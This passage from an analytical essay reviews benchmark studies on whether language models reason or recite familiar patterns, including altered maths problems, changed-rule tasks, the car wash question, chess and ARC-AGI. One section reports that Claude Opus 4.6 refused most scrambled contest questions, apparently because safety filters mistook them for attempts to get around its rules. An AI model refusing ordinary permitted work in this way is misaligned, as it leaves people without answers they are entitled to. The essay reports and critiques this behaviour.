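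Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the Alice problem became public. It solved that problem nearly every time but did badly on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem, and it also scored high on the original and low on the version with Bob. This shows that training on the problem could produce Claude's results, though it does not prove that Claude had seen the problem in training.

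Reasoning models did better but were still unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% on a version of the problem about friends instead of siblings, although it scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94.3% on MATH-500 but 0.3% on the friends problem. The accuracy of most reasoning models still varied widely with the numbers in the problem. The exceptions were OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, which averaged above 70% and varied only a little, though the researchers could not rule out that these models had been trained on similar problems.

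The study appeared in January 2026, but its models are much older. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini date from early 2025. The problems also all belong to one small family, a limitation that Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge. The results show that a model can score highly on competition mathematics and still get an easy problem wrong because of the numbers in it, but not how often this happens on other problems or whether it still happens in current models.

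### Scrambled text and refusals

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder problems. It altered the text of questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. One alteration put "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. Except in the "not not" version, the instructions explained how to recover the original.

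Averaged over the 13 alterations, the drops in accuracy were:

| Model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3 30B (open-weight) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron 7B (open-weight) | 53% |

Claude's result has a different cause from the other models' results. It refused to answer most of the questions that involved rearranging symbols, and the benchmark counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that the scrambled text triggered Claude's safety filters because it resembled an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal is as useless as a wrong answer to someone who needs an answer, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have solved the problem. A benchmark that reported refusals separately would measure its ability more fairly.

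The open-weight models' results depended heavily on the type of change. All the models did fairly well with "not not" and with substitute words. They did worst when words were broken into separate letters, with some models scoring 0%. Separate letters produce different tokens from whole words, so the model receives very different input from the original sentence. Decoding that input is a separate task, much like decoding McCoy's ciphers. Breaking words into letters is therefore more than a surface change, even though a patient person could undo it by hand.

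Even Gemini, a leading model, fell from 99% to 65% on the 2024 problems when the text ran up and down the columns of a grid instead of back and forth along the rows. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the problem. Some smaller models also wrote very long responses without reaching a correct answer. Nemotron 7B averaged 27,000 tokens per answer on one alteration and got none right. The limit was 32,000 tokens, and any answer that reached it counted as wrong.

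To test models without making them decode altered text, the researchers put several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models they tested, which had 7 to 120 billion weights, did worse on that problem than when it was given alone. The proprietary models were again less affected.

### New inputs for old code

In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can predict what software will do. They took tests from public Python projects, hid the expected result and asked models to work it out from the surrounding code. They then had a language model rewrite the tests with new inputs, and ran the unchanged code to get the new results.

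All seven models did worse on the rewritten tests. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 69.1% to 65.0%, GPT-4.1 mini from 66.6% to 58.8%, and Qwen 2.5 14B from 50.8% to 42.0%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models rely partly on memory, which is plausible because the original tests are public.

However, the model that rewrote the tests was supposed to design "a more complex test case" and consider edge cases (unusual inputs that programs often mishandle). The new tests may therefore be harder, in which case we would expect some of the drop even from a good programmer.

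Another of their results counts against memory as the main cause. In the tests above, the models received the exact files that the code used. When a search program chose the files, scores were lower and the gap between original and rewritten tests shrank to 2.5 points or less. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 58.5% on the original tests and 57.2% on the rewritten ones. If the models had been relying on remembered answers, the gap should have grown when the files were less useful. Seeing the right files may also have helped them remember, but extra difficulty explains at least as much of the gap.

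### What a lower score can establish

A fair change to a problem's wording or numbers can show that a published score overstates how well a model solves that type of problem. Explaining why takes more evidence, because a lower score on the variants could come from leaked answers, harder arithmetic, an unfamiliar answer format, an ambiguous sentence or a failure to recognise that the structure is the same. Only the last is close to what critics mean by a lack of reasoning. Nezhurina and colleagues came nearest to isolating it because they tested each of the simpler steps separately.

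The finding is about reliability. GPT-4 solved the Alice problem with some numbers but not others, so neither "it reasons" nor "it doesn't reason" describes it well. It had a method that worked in some cases, but it did something else in others. This supports the pattern-completion view of GPT-4, but not the stronger claim that a model of this kind can never learn to use the method every time.

Leading models usually lose fewer points than weaker ones. GPT-4o barely changed on the GSM-Symbolic variants, and GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on scrambled contest problems that much smaller models failed. But in the re-evaluation by Długosz and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B and the much weaker Gemma 2B Instruct both lost about 2.5 points, falling from 90.0% to 87.6% and from 10.0% to 7.5%. Their estimated odds ratios were also similar, at 0.58 and 0.63. However, the larger model's mistakes rose by about a quarter,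 while the smaller model's rose by only 3%.

The leading models also differ from the others in more than size. They tend to be newer, have had more training in reasoning, and may have seen more published tests. Testing several generations of models on private pairs of problems would help to separate these causes. For now, the results suggest that new names, numbers and wording only slightly lower the best models' scores on school and contest mathematics. Predictions extrapolated from benchmark scores are therefore unlikely to fail because of such changes alone.

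## Do models follow the problem as stated when it contradicts the familiar version?

If only the names and numbers in a problem change, the usual method still works, so a model that applies it out of habit still gets the right answer. Other tests change the problem so that the usual approach gives a wrong answer. The question may state a changed rule, such as doing arithmetic in base 9, or include an ordinary fact that makes the obvious answer wrong, such as the baker selling loaves instead of rolls. Because a memorised answer is wrong in these tests, leaked questions are less likely to inflate a model's score.

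### Eleven tasks with a changed rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed one rule in each of 11 tasks and compared models' performance on the changed and standard versions. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and early versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2.

One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 62 goes like this:

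1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The carried 1 starts a new column, and the answer is 100.

The base-9 number 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 in base 10, and 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written "100" in base 9. Base-10 addition would give 89, which can't be right because base 9 has no digit 9. The procedure is the one children learn at school, except that you carry at 9 instead of 10.

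To find out whether a model had missed the new rule, the researchers added a comprehension check, a much easier question that a model can answer only by using that rule. For base 9 they asked which number comes next. After 18 comes 20, not 19. These are GPT-4's results when the instructions told it to think step by step:

| Task | Changed rule | Standard version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
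|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predict a Python program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Complete a trio in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Recall a note from a famous tune | A different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |

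GPT-4 could nearly always count in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong. It still did far better than random guessing, which would almost never give the right sum. The models beat chance on most tasks, although GPT-4 was close to chance when judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. Wu, Qiu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist in the same model. They also found that models that scored higher on the standard tasks usually scored higher on the changed ones, so ordinary benchmarks still give some indication of which model will adapt better.

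People would also find base 9 harder than base 10. The researchers argue that people might do worse when rushed, but not when they have ample time to think and revise. They did not test this, and they accept that it is debatable whether the models had enough room to work through the problems.

The paper's results for base 8 and base 9 are a better reply. Programmers often use base 8 and hardly anyone uses base 9, yet carrying at eight is no easier than carrying at nine. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. With the instruction, it got 60.2% and 38.6%. As with the shift ciphers, the model did better on the more common version, even though that version was no simpler.

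### Stating a rule and showing it

That version of GPT-4 dates from March 2023. In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5, on arithmetic with altered numbers or symbols. They took the calculations from GSM8K's worked solutions and applied one of nine rules, such as making every result negative, reading "+" as multiplication or exchanging two digits. Each of the five test sets had 405 problems.

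Suppose the rule swaps the digits 1 and 2. Then 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20, which is 233, and swapping the digits back gives 133, which is also the ordinary answer. The two answers match in about a fifth of the problems, so a model that ignores the new rule scores about 20%.

The models received the rule in words, a set of solved examples from which to infer it, or both:

| Model | Neither | 512 examples | Rule in words | Both |
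|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9% | 65.2% | 83.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 47.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 38.7% | 63.5% | 72.2% |

Every model in the table except GPT-5 did better with a short statement of the rule than with 512 examples of it. So these models can usually follow a stated rule that contradicts ordinary arithmetic, but they have more trouble working it out from examples. Some mistakes in the "rule in words" column may come from vague wording. A statement that two digits "were exchanged" doesn't specify whether to exchange them in the answer too, which examples would show.

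When Qwen2.5 72B answered incorrectly with few examples, it often gave the ordinary arithmetic result. With more examples, it made this mistake less and instead made more failed attempts to apply the new rule. For exchanged or reversed digits, however, it still often used ordinary arithmetic after 512 examples.

One rule, which rotates a number's digits by two places, produced the opposite mistake. The rule leaves a two-digit number unchanged, so the ordinary answer is often correct. Qwen2.5 72B did worse on this rule when the prompt stated it than when the prompt gave only examples. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model told of a new rule may expect it to change every answer. They had no human results for comparison.

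### Familiar facts in an unfamiliar document

A document can also contradict what a model remembers about the world. For the benchmark *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each article, with invented names, dates and numbers that had to be coherent. For example, if an article gave numbers of dead and injured, the invented figures had to add up to the invented total.

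All nine models did slightly worse on the fictitious articles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B from 93.7% to 90.3%, and Olmo 3 7B Think from 80.9% to 75.6%. Claude's drop means it made 78% more errors. The drop was larger on reasoning questions whose answers changed in the new version, where every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. When the answer stayed the same, only three of the nine dropped significantly.

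The models almost never recited the real facts. Between 1.0% and 3.2% of their wrong answers to those reasoning questions matched the real-world answer, depending on the model. Familiarity must have helped in some less direct way, perhaps by making it easier to keep track of who did what or to confirm an answer, but the study does not identify how.

Accuracy also fell as the researchers replaced more of the names and numbers, until about half had been changed, and then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A half-altered article contains false statements about people and places the model still recognises, while a fully invented one contains little that the model could confuse with real facts. Documents that differ from a well-known case in only a few details may therefore be harder for models than wholly new ones.

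### A car wash 50 metres away

The problems so far have included the changed rule or the new facts in their text, but people making everyday requests leave out what seems obvious. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the best-known example to a post on the social network Mastodon. The writer wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

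The company Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model ten times. Only 11 models were right on a single try, and five were right all ten times: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 was right seven times. Given the same forced choice, 71.5% of 10,000 people on the feedback platform Rapidata correctly chose driving, which was better than most models did.

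Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, older model, got a perfect score while GPT-5 got 70%, which suggests that answering "drive" is not always a sign of better reasoning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *The Model Says Walk*, using 500 questions of the same kind called the Heuristic Override Benchmark. In each main question, a noticeable cue such as a short distance or a low price favours one option, but an unstated constraint rules it out. They asked 14 models every question ten times.

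By the strictest count, a model gets credit for a question only if all ten of its answers are right. Even a model that is right 95% of the time would get all ten right only 60% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, earning credit for 74.6% of the 500 questions. Counting each answer separately, the models averaged 84.2% on the 142 questions with a hidden constraint. They averaged only 61.5% when the constraint was that an object, like the car, had to be at the destination, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% for the other kinds of constraint.

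### Taking the constraint away

Two models can both answer the car wash question correctly by recommending driving, one because the car has to be there and the other because driving seems the safer advice. Also asking about an errand that doesn't require the car, such as buying a gift card at the car wash, would distinguish them. The model that considered the car should switch to walking, and the other will still recommend driving.

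The benchmark included 141 rewrites without the constraint, so the obvious answer was correct. Yet 12 of the 14 models did worse on them by the strict count, and 11 did by average accuracy. Some of the right answers with the constraint may have come from a general tendency to choose the more cautious option, which is correct when the constraint applies, rather than from taking the constraint into account.

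Li and colleagues now consider this comparison too loose to prove the point. The rewrites often changed more than the constraint, and only 4 of the 100 pairs they audited met their later standard. The language model that graded the answers also had access to the constraint. When the researchers tested such a grader on other questions, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong because it applied a constraint that no longer held. The benchmark's questions with hints had a similar weakness. The most explicit version of the car wash question asks how to get the car there, a different and easier question.

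They therefore built a second test, CORE-100, with 100 pairs that differ by only a few words. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four agreed on the best option and that option changed between the versions. Ten models then chose between two options seven times for each question. The researchers measured each model's selectivity:

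S = P(constrained option when the constraint applies) − P(same option when it does not)

The "constrained option" is the one the constraint calls for, such as driving. A model that always picks it scores 100% on ordinary questions but has a selectivity of zero.

| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
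| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly whenever the constraint applied. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, however, it usually made the same choice after the constraint was removed, so its correct answers there are no evidence that the constraint affected its choice. All ten models followed a constraint that had been removed more often than they missed one that applied, so a test made only of constrained questions overrates all of them. The human figures overstate human performance because questions were selected for the test based on whether the raters agreed on them.

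A model that gives the same answer to both versions in a pair may still have considered the constraint. It may have had a different reason each time, and driving home with a lamp is reasonable anyway. The pairs show only how much a model's choices depend on the constraint. The better models did well overall by that measure, but cases like the original problem, where the car or some other object had to be at the destination, remained difficult. The ten models chose correctly in 73% of these cases, and GPT-5.4 in only 47%.

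### How a short distance outweighs the car

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. For seven open-weight models, they calculated a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. A model that treated the car as a requirement would have a negative score at every distance. Instead, each model's scores for the car wash fell with distance much as its scores for the coffee shop did, only from a lower starting point:

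s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant negative number. The need for the car counts as one more reason to drive, and a short distance can outweigh it. Qwen3-32B, for example, switched from walking to driving at about 5 kilometres for coffee and about 2 kilometres for the car wash, so it would still recommend walking to a car wash one kilometre away, even though the car has to be there.

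GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to recommend driving at the original short distance. Even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, it favoured walking by odds of only about 2.5 to 1, and the need for the car was enough to reverse that preference. On the 500-question benchmark, it correctly answered only 31.7% of the questions about objects at the destination.

The calculation measures the model's immediate preference, before it has written any reasoning, so it doesn't show what a reasoning model would decide after thinking. But the benchmark, where models could write freely, showed a similar pattern. On 19 scenarios, average accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one.

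### Newer models and harder traps

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested newer models on 1,145 requests for something impossible, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request included prices, times or distances that invited a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, avoided the trap 54.8% and 45.5% of the time. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did so 44.5% and 41.2% of the time.

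These scores are a poor estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only requests that had fooled a strong model and rewrote many of them until they did. The scores are more useful for comparing framings. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but avoided only 14.4% of these traps. CORE-100 gave it two options to choose from, while here it had to question a request that seemed to call for a plan or a number. The way requests were selected may also have lowered some models' scores more than others'.

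*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six recent models on open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact were different. It likewise found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of the other four but far from perfect. All six did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where consequences often follow from stable mechanisms.

### A missing ability or an unused one?

A model that gives the answer to the familiar version may be unable to work out the right one, or it may be able to but not do so. An experimenter can test between these explanations by changing something that could prompt the model to use a method it already has but could hardly teach it a new one.

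A single worked example raised GPT-4's accuracy at addition in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%. One example is very little teaching, so GPT-4 must already have been able to add in base 8. In base 9, one example raised its accuracy only from 38.6% to 48.1%, and it took 16 to reach 88.4%. This slower improvement suggests that GPT-4 partly lacked the ability to add in base 9.

Experiments with hints suggest the same for everyday facts. In another version of CORE-100, the researchers added a clause stating the prerequisite, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry. For comparison, they added an irrelevant clause of similar length about the colour of the couch's cover. The useful clause raised accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one for Llama 4 Scout and by 12 for GPT-OSS-120B. The strongest models gained less, but they had less room to improve. The weaker models could evidently use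 the fact when it was stated, and had otherwise failed to recall it or give it enough weight.

Results from general reminders are less encouraging. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal raised its strict score on the 500 questions from 65.8% to 74.8%, which suggests it had an ability it wasn't using. But the same instruction slightly lowered its selectivity on CORE-100. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and model brought a significant gain, of 0.04. Prompting DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable made it more cautious, but no better at recognizing when caution was needed. It chose the constrained option 31 points more often when there was no constraint.

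This weakens the strongest claim for unused ability. Wu, Xue and colleagues concluded that models know the relevant facts but suppress them, partly because short instructions to check feasibility greatly improved their scores. However, all of the requests were impossible, so a model that had only become more likely to refuse would have improved just as much. They also took cases where four models had noticed the trap but gone along with it anyway, and asked those models about the underlying fact on its own. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence of unused knowledge in those cases, but the models had already shown that knowledge by noticing the trap. The experiment left out answers that never mentioned the problem, which made up 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers.

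The text surrounding a problem can greatly affect whether a model answers it correctly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 attempts with a short prompt that structured its reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt from a commercial product, it answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one version and 6 of 20 with another. The model could clearly produce the right answer and the reason for it, but one question is not enough to tell how general this effect is.

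Longer reasoning has not helped much. In *MemoReason*, GPT-OSS-20B's gap between real and fictitious articles was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high effort. On CORE-100, telling four models to think step by step changed their selectivity by about 0.01 or less. Some of these models reason before answering anyway, so the instruction may have added little.

Training on some rules did not reliably teach a model to infer new ones either. O'Brien and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on eight of their nine rules and tested it on the ninth. Its accuracy rose by 31.3 points when the held-out rule was to make results negative, but fell by 25.5 points when it was to exchange digits. A small model, then, does seem to lack the general skill of working out an unfamiliar rule. When large models fail to apply a stated rule or a common fact, they more often seem to have the skill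 or knowledge they need but use it unreliably.

If a model has an ability but doesn't use it, a better prompt or a little more training may suddenly bring the ability out, so the failure is weak evidence about how next year's models will do. If the model lacks the ability, rewording the question won't help, and the model will need training that supplies it.

A model that has an ability but uses it only when given a hint is still a problem for people who rely on it today. A hint works only if someone knows which fact the model will overlook, and a person who thinks to mention that the car must be at the car wash already knows the answer. Tests that spell out every requirement will therefore overstate how well models handle ordinary requests. Errors should be most common when a familiar cue strongly suggests one answer and the request leaves out the fact that rules it out.

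## Can models solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

Most of the problem is still familiar when a model adds in base 9 or decides how to get to a car wash. Researchers can test models on less familiar problems, such as chess positions that nobody has played or games whose rules they don't explain. They can also ask a question that nobody has answered, so the answer can't be in the training data. These problems are new in different ways, and a model that can handle one may not be able to handle another.

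### Chess positions without precedent

Pleiss and colleagues tested models on 500 chess positions at each of three levels of familiarity: well-known openings, positions reached by random legal moves, and boards with the pieces placed at random. A model received each position as a line of text and recommended one move. The chess program Stockfish then estimated how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as a loss of ten pawns.

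Some of the models could not even keep to the rules. This table gives the share of their moves that were legal:

| Model | Openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 18% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 72% | 32% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97% | 79% | 35% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Even when the researchers excluded illegal moves, the GPT models without reasoning did no better on the scattered boards than a program that picks legal moves at random. Other companies' models also did worse on the scattered boards. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash chose illegal moves on 0.2% of the openings and 51.6% of the scattered boards. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 2.2% and 72.0%, although the second figure falls to 54.3% without the answers that hit a length limit.

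Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence, because a weak move may only mean that the position is difficult, while the rules are the same on every board. However, the player to move is in check on 54% of the scattered boards, compared with 0.4% of the openings, and a player in check must get out of it. When GPT-5 reasoned, it broke the rules on 21.9% of the scattered boards with a check and only 0.9% of those without one, so most of its remaining illegal moves came from this rule. Checks don't explain all the illegal moves, because GPT-4o's also became more common on boards without a check, rising from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% with scattered pieces.

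GPT-5 used about 3,400 reasoning tokens on an opening and 17,000 on a scattered board, where its average move still lost the equivalent of a knight or bishop. Pleiss and colleagues suspect that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it already knows, partly because each 1,000 tokens reduced GPT-5's losses by 22.5% in the openings but only 3.8% on the scattered boards. But those figures are the total improvement divided by the tokens used, so they tend to be lower for positions that take more calculation. Reasoning also raised the share of legal moves from 35% to 88% on boards that GPT-5 had almost certainly never seen, which is hard to explain as better recall.

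The study also found that, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average loss fell by 70% in the openings but by only 6% on the scattered boards. Testing only openings would therefore have overstated the models' overall progress. However, this comparison used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it left out the improvement that mattered most, more extensive reasoning. The researchers had no human results for these positions and tested no model released after February 2026.

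### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chess has fixed rules, so only the positions can be new. In ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of puzzles for measuring how efficiently a system learns, the rule also changes from puzzle to puzzle.

In a very simple invented puzzle, three example grids each contain a green loop on a black background. In the three matching output grids, the inside of the loop is yellow. The solver then gets a fourth grid with two loops, one of which has a gap, and has to draw the output. Most people would fill the closed loop and leave the other one empty.

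The puzzles come in three versions:

| Version | The solver's task | Time people need | Early AI results | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | Find a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 30 seconds | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| 2 (2025) | The same, with rules that combine several steps | About 5 minutes | 24% (2025 competition winner) | 95.8% |
| 3 (2026) | Play a game without knowing its rules or its goal | Usually a few minutes | Below 1% (March 2026) | 100% |

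ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, lists the latest scores in *Results*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the best score on versions 2 and 3 and is tied for the best on version 1.

For five years, scores on version 1 of the ARC-AGI benchmark improved little as models grew larger. GPT-4.5 scored about 10%, while people consistently scored above 95%, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. Chollet took this as evidence that more pre-training alone does not produce flexible intelligence.

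In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on version 1 within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", but noted that OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles. Chollet argued, also as quoted by Willison, that o3 searches for a chain of reasoning that works like a program written for the puzzle at hand, and that this program recombines the model's existing knowledge. On this account, these scores showed that models could solve some new problems if they worked on them during the test.

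High scores on version 2 are harder to interpret. Its standard test set has only 120 puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so a score of 95.8% means 115 correct. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) credits reasoning models with real progress but believes that practice on similar puzzles also inflated their scores on both early versions. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat the cycle millions of times. As evidence, the foundation cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which matched the numbers in a grid to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that raised its score.

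If practice raised ARC-AGI scores, critics have a point that the benchmark partly measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle. The foundation concluded that keeping individual puzzles secret is no longer enough, and that a private test set has to differ in kind from the public examples.

### Games without instructions

Version 3 shows the player a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, with a few keys to press or cells to click. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. In testing, a program that pressed keys at random for a million steps was not supposed to pass any later level.

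To keep the games different from one another, the designers checked whether a single program could solve two of them and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar. This gives "new" a fairly exact meaning, but it measures how much the games in the test differ from each other, not from a model's training data.

The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number needed by people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Trying every key adds to a player's action count, while thinking does not. About 500 members of the public played the games for comparison, earning $115 per 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed.

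Early results on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to strongly support the pattern-completion view, but later models scored much higher. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the second score "scandalous" in light of the first. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 later that month. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how the testers connected it to the benchmark's games.

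The connecting program, or harness, determines what a model can remember between moves. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and compressed long histories. OpenAI announced the 99.9% score, which *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to the harness.

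ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has the figures needed to judge this criticism:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

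The harness clearly made a large difference to the score, but it gave Astra a better memory of its own play, not information about the rules. People also remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the higher score is at least as fair as the lower one for comparing Astra with people. The lower score is better for comparing different companies' models under the same conditions.

On 96% of levels, Astra, running at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the typical person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. Astra's notes help to explain its performance. It recorded the positions of objects, what each control did and the steps still to come in a shorthand it made up for the game. This is much closer to working out rules than to recalling a similar screen. But a full run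 of Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000, while the human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

ARC Prize called the result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but did not claim that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed mechanics and a definite way to win, unlike most situations outside a test. Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found the result impressive. He also felt vindicated, because he had long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra's notes looked like such a model. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, and expected it to work best where a program can check the answer.

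Other scores on the list give him some support. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, were close on version 2, at 83.9% and 81.7%. On version 3 they scored 72.4% and 2.6%. Part of that gap may come from the harness, which the list does not specify, but a high score on one kind of new puzzle was evidently a poor predictor of the score on the next kind. The version 3 games Astra played were unfamiliar, but their format was not entirely so, because developers had known it for months by September. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that reported 100% on the public games in July.

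Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of the same board game. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of learning from limited experience, so improvement over ten attempts is closer to what he wanted to measure than a high score on the first attempt.

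The scores rose so quickly that a sceptic who treated the March results as a lasting limit was wrong within six months. A forecaster who extrapolated from the scores up to early July would also have missed the jump.

### New answers to old questions

Unlike a puzzle, whose designer knows the solution, an open problem in mathematics has no known solution, so a model that solves one can't be recalling a published answer. Models improved at difficult mathematics throughout 2026. On the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% early in the year, and Claude Fable 5 later scored about 88%, 13 points higher than GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

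In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* switches can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three switches. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster algorithms existed, but the hypothesis held that there is some constant *c* above zero for which no algorithm can always finish within 2^(*cn*) steps.

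Refuting it required an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponent were the square root of *n*. With 10,000 switches, the algorithm would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for one with *c* = 0.1. Even 2¹⁰⁰ steps is far too many for any computer, so the result is mostly of theoretical importance. OpenAI and Anthropic each produced a refutation. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

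The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and computer checks have confirmed it. It is weaker evidence of what Claude could have done alone, because Alpöge guided the approach, at least until the last stages.

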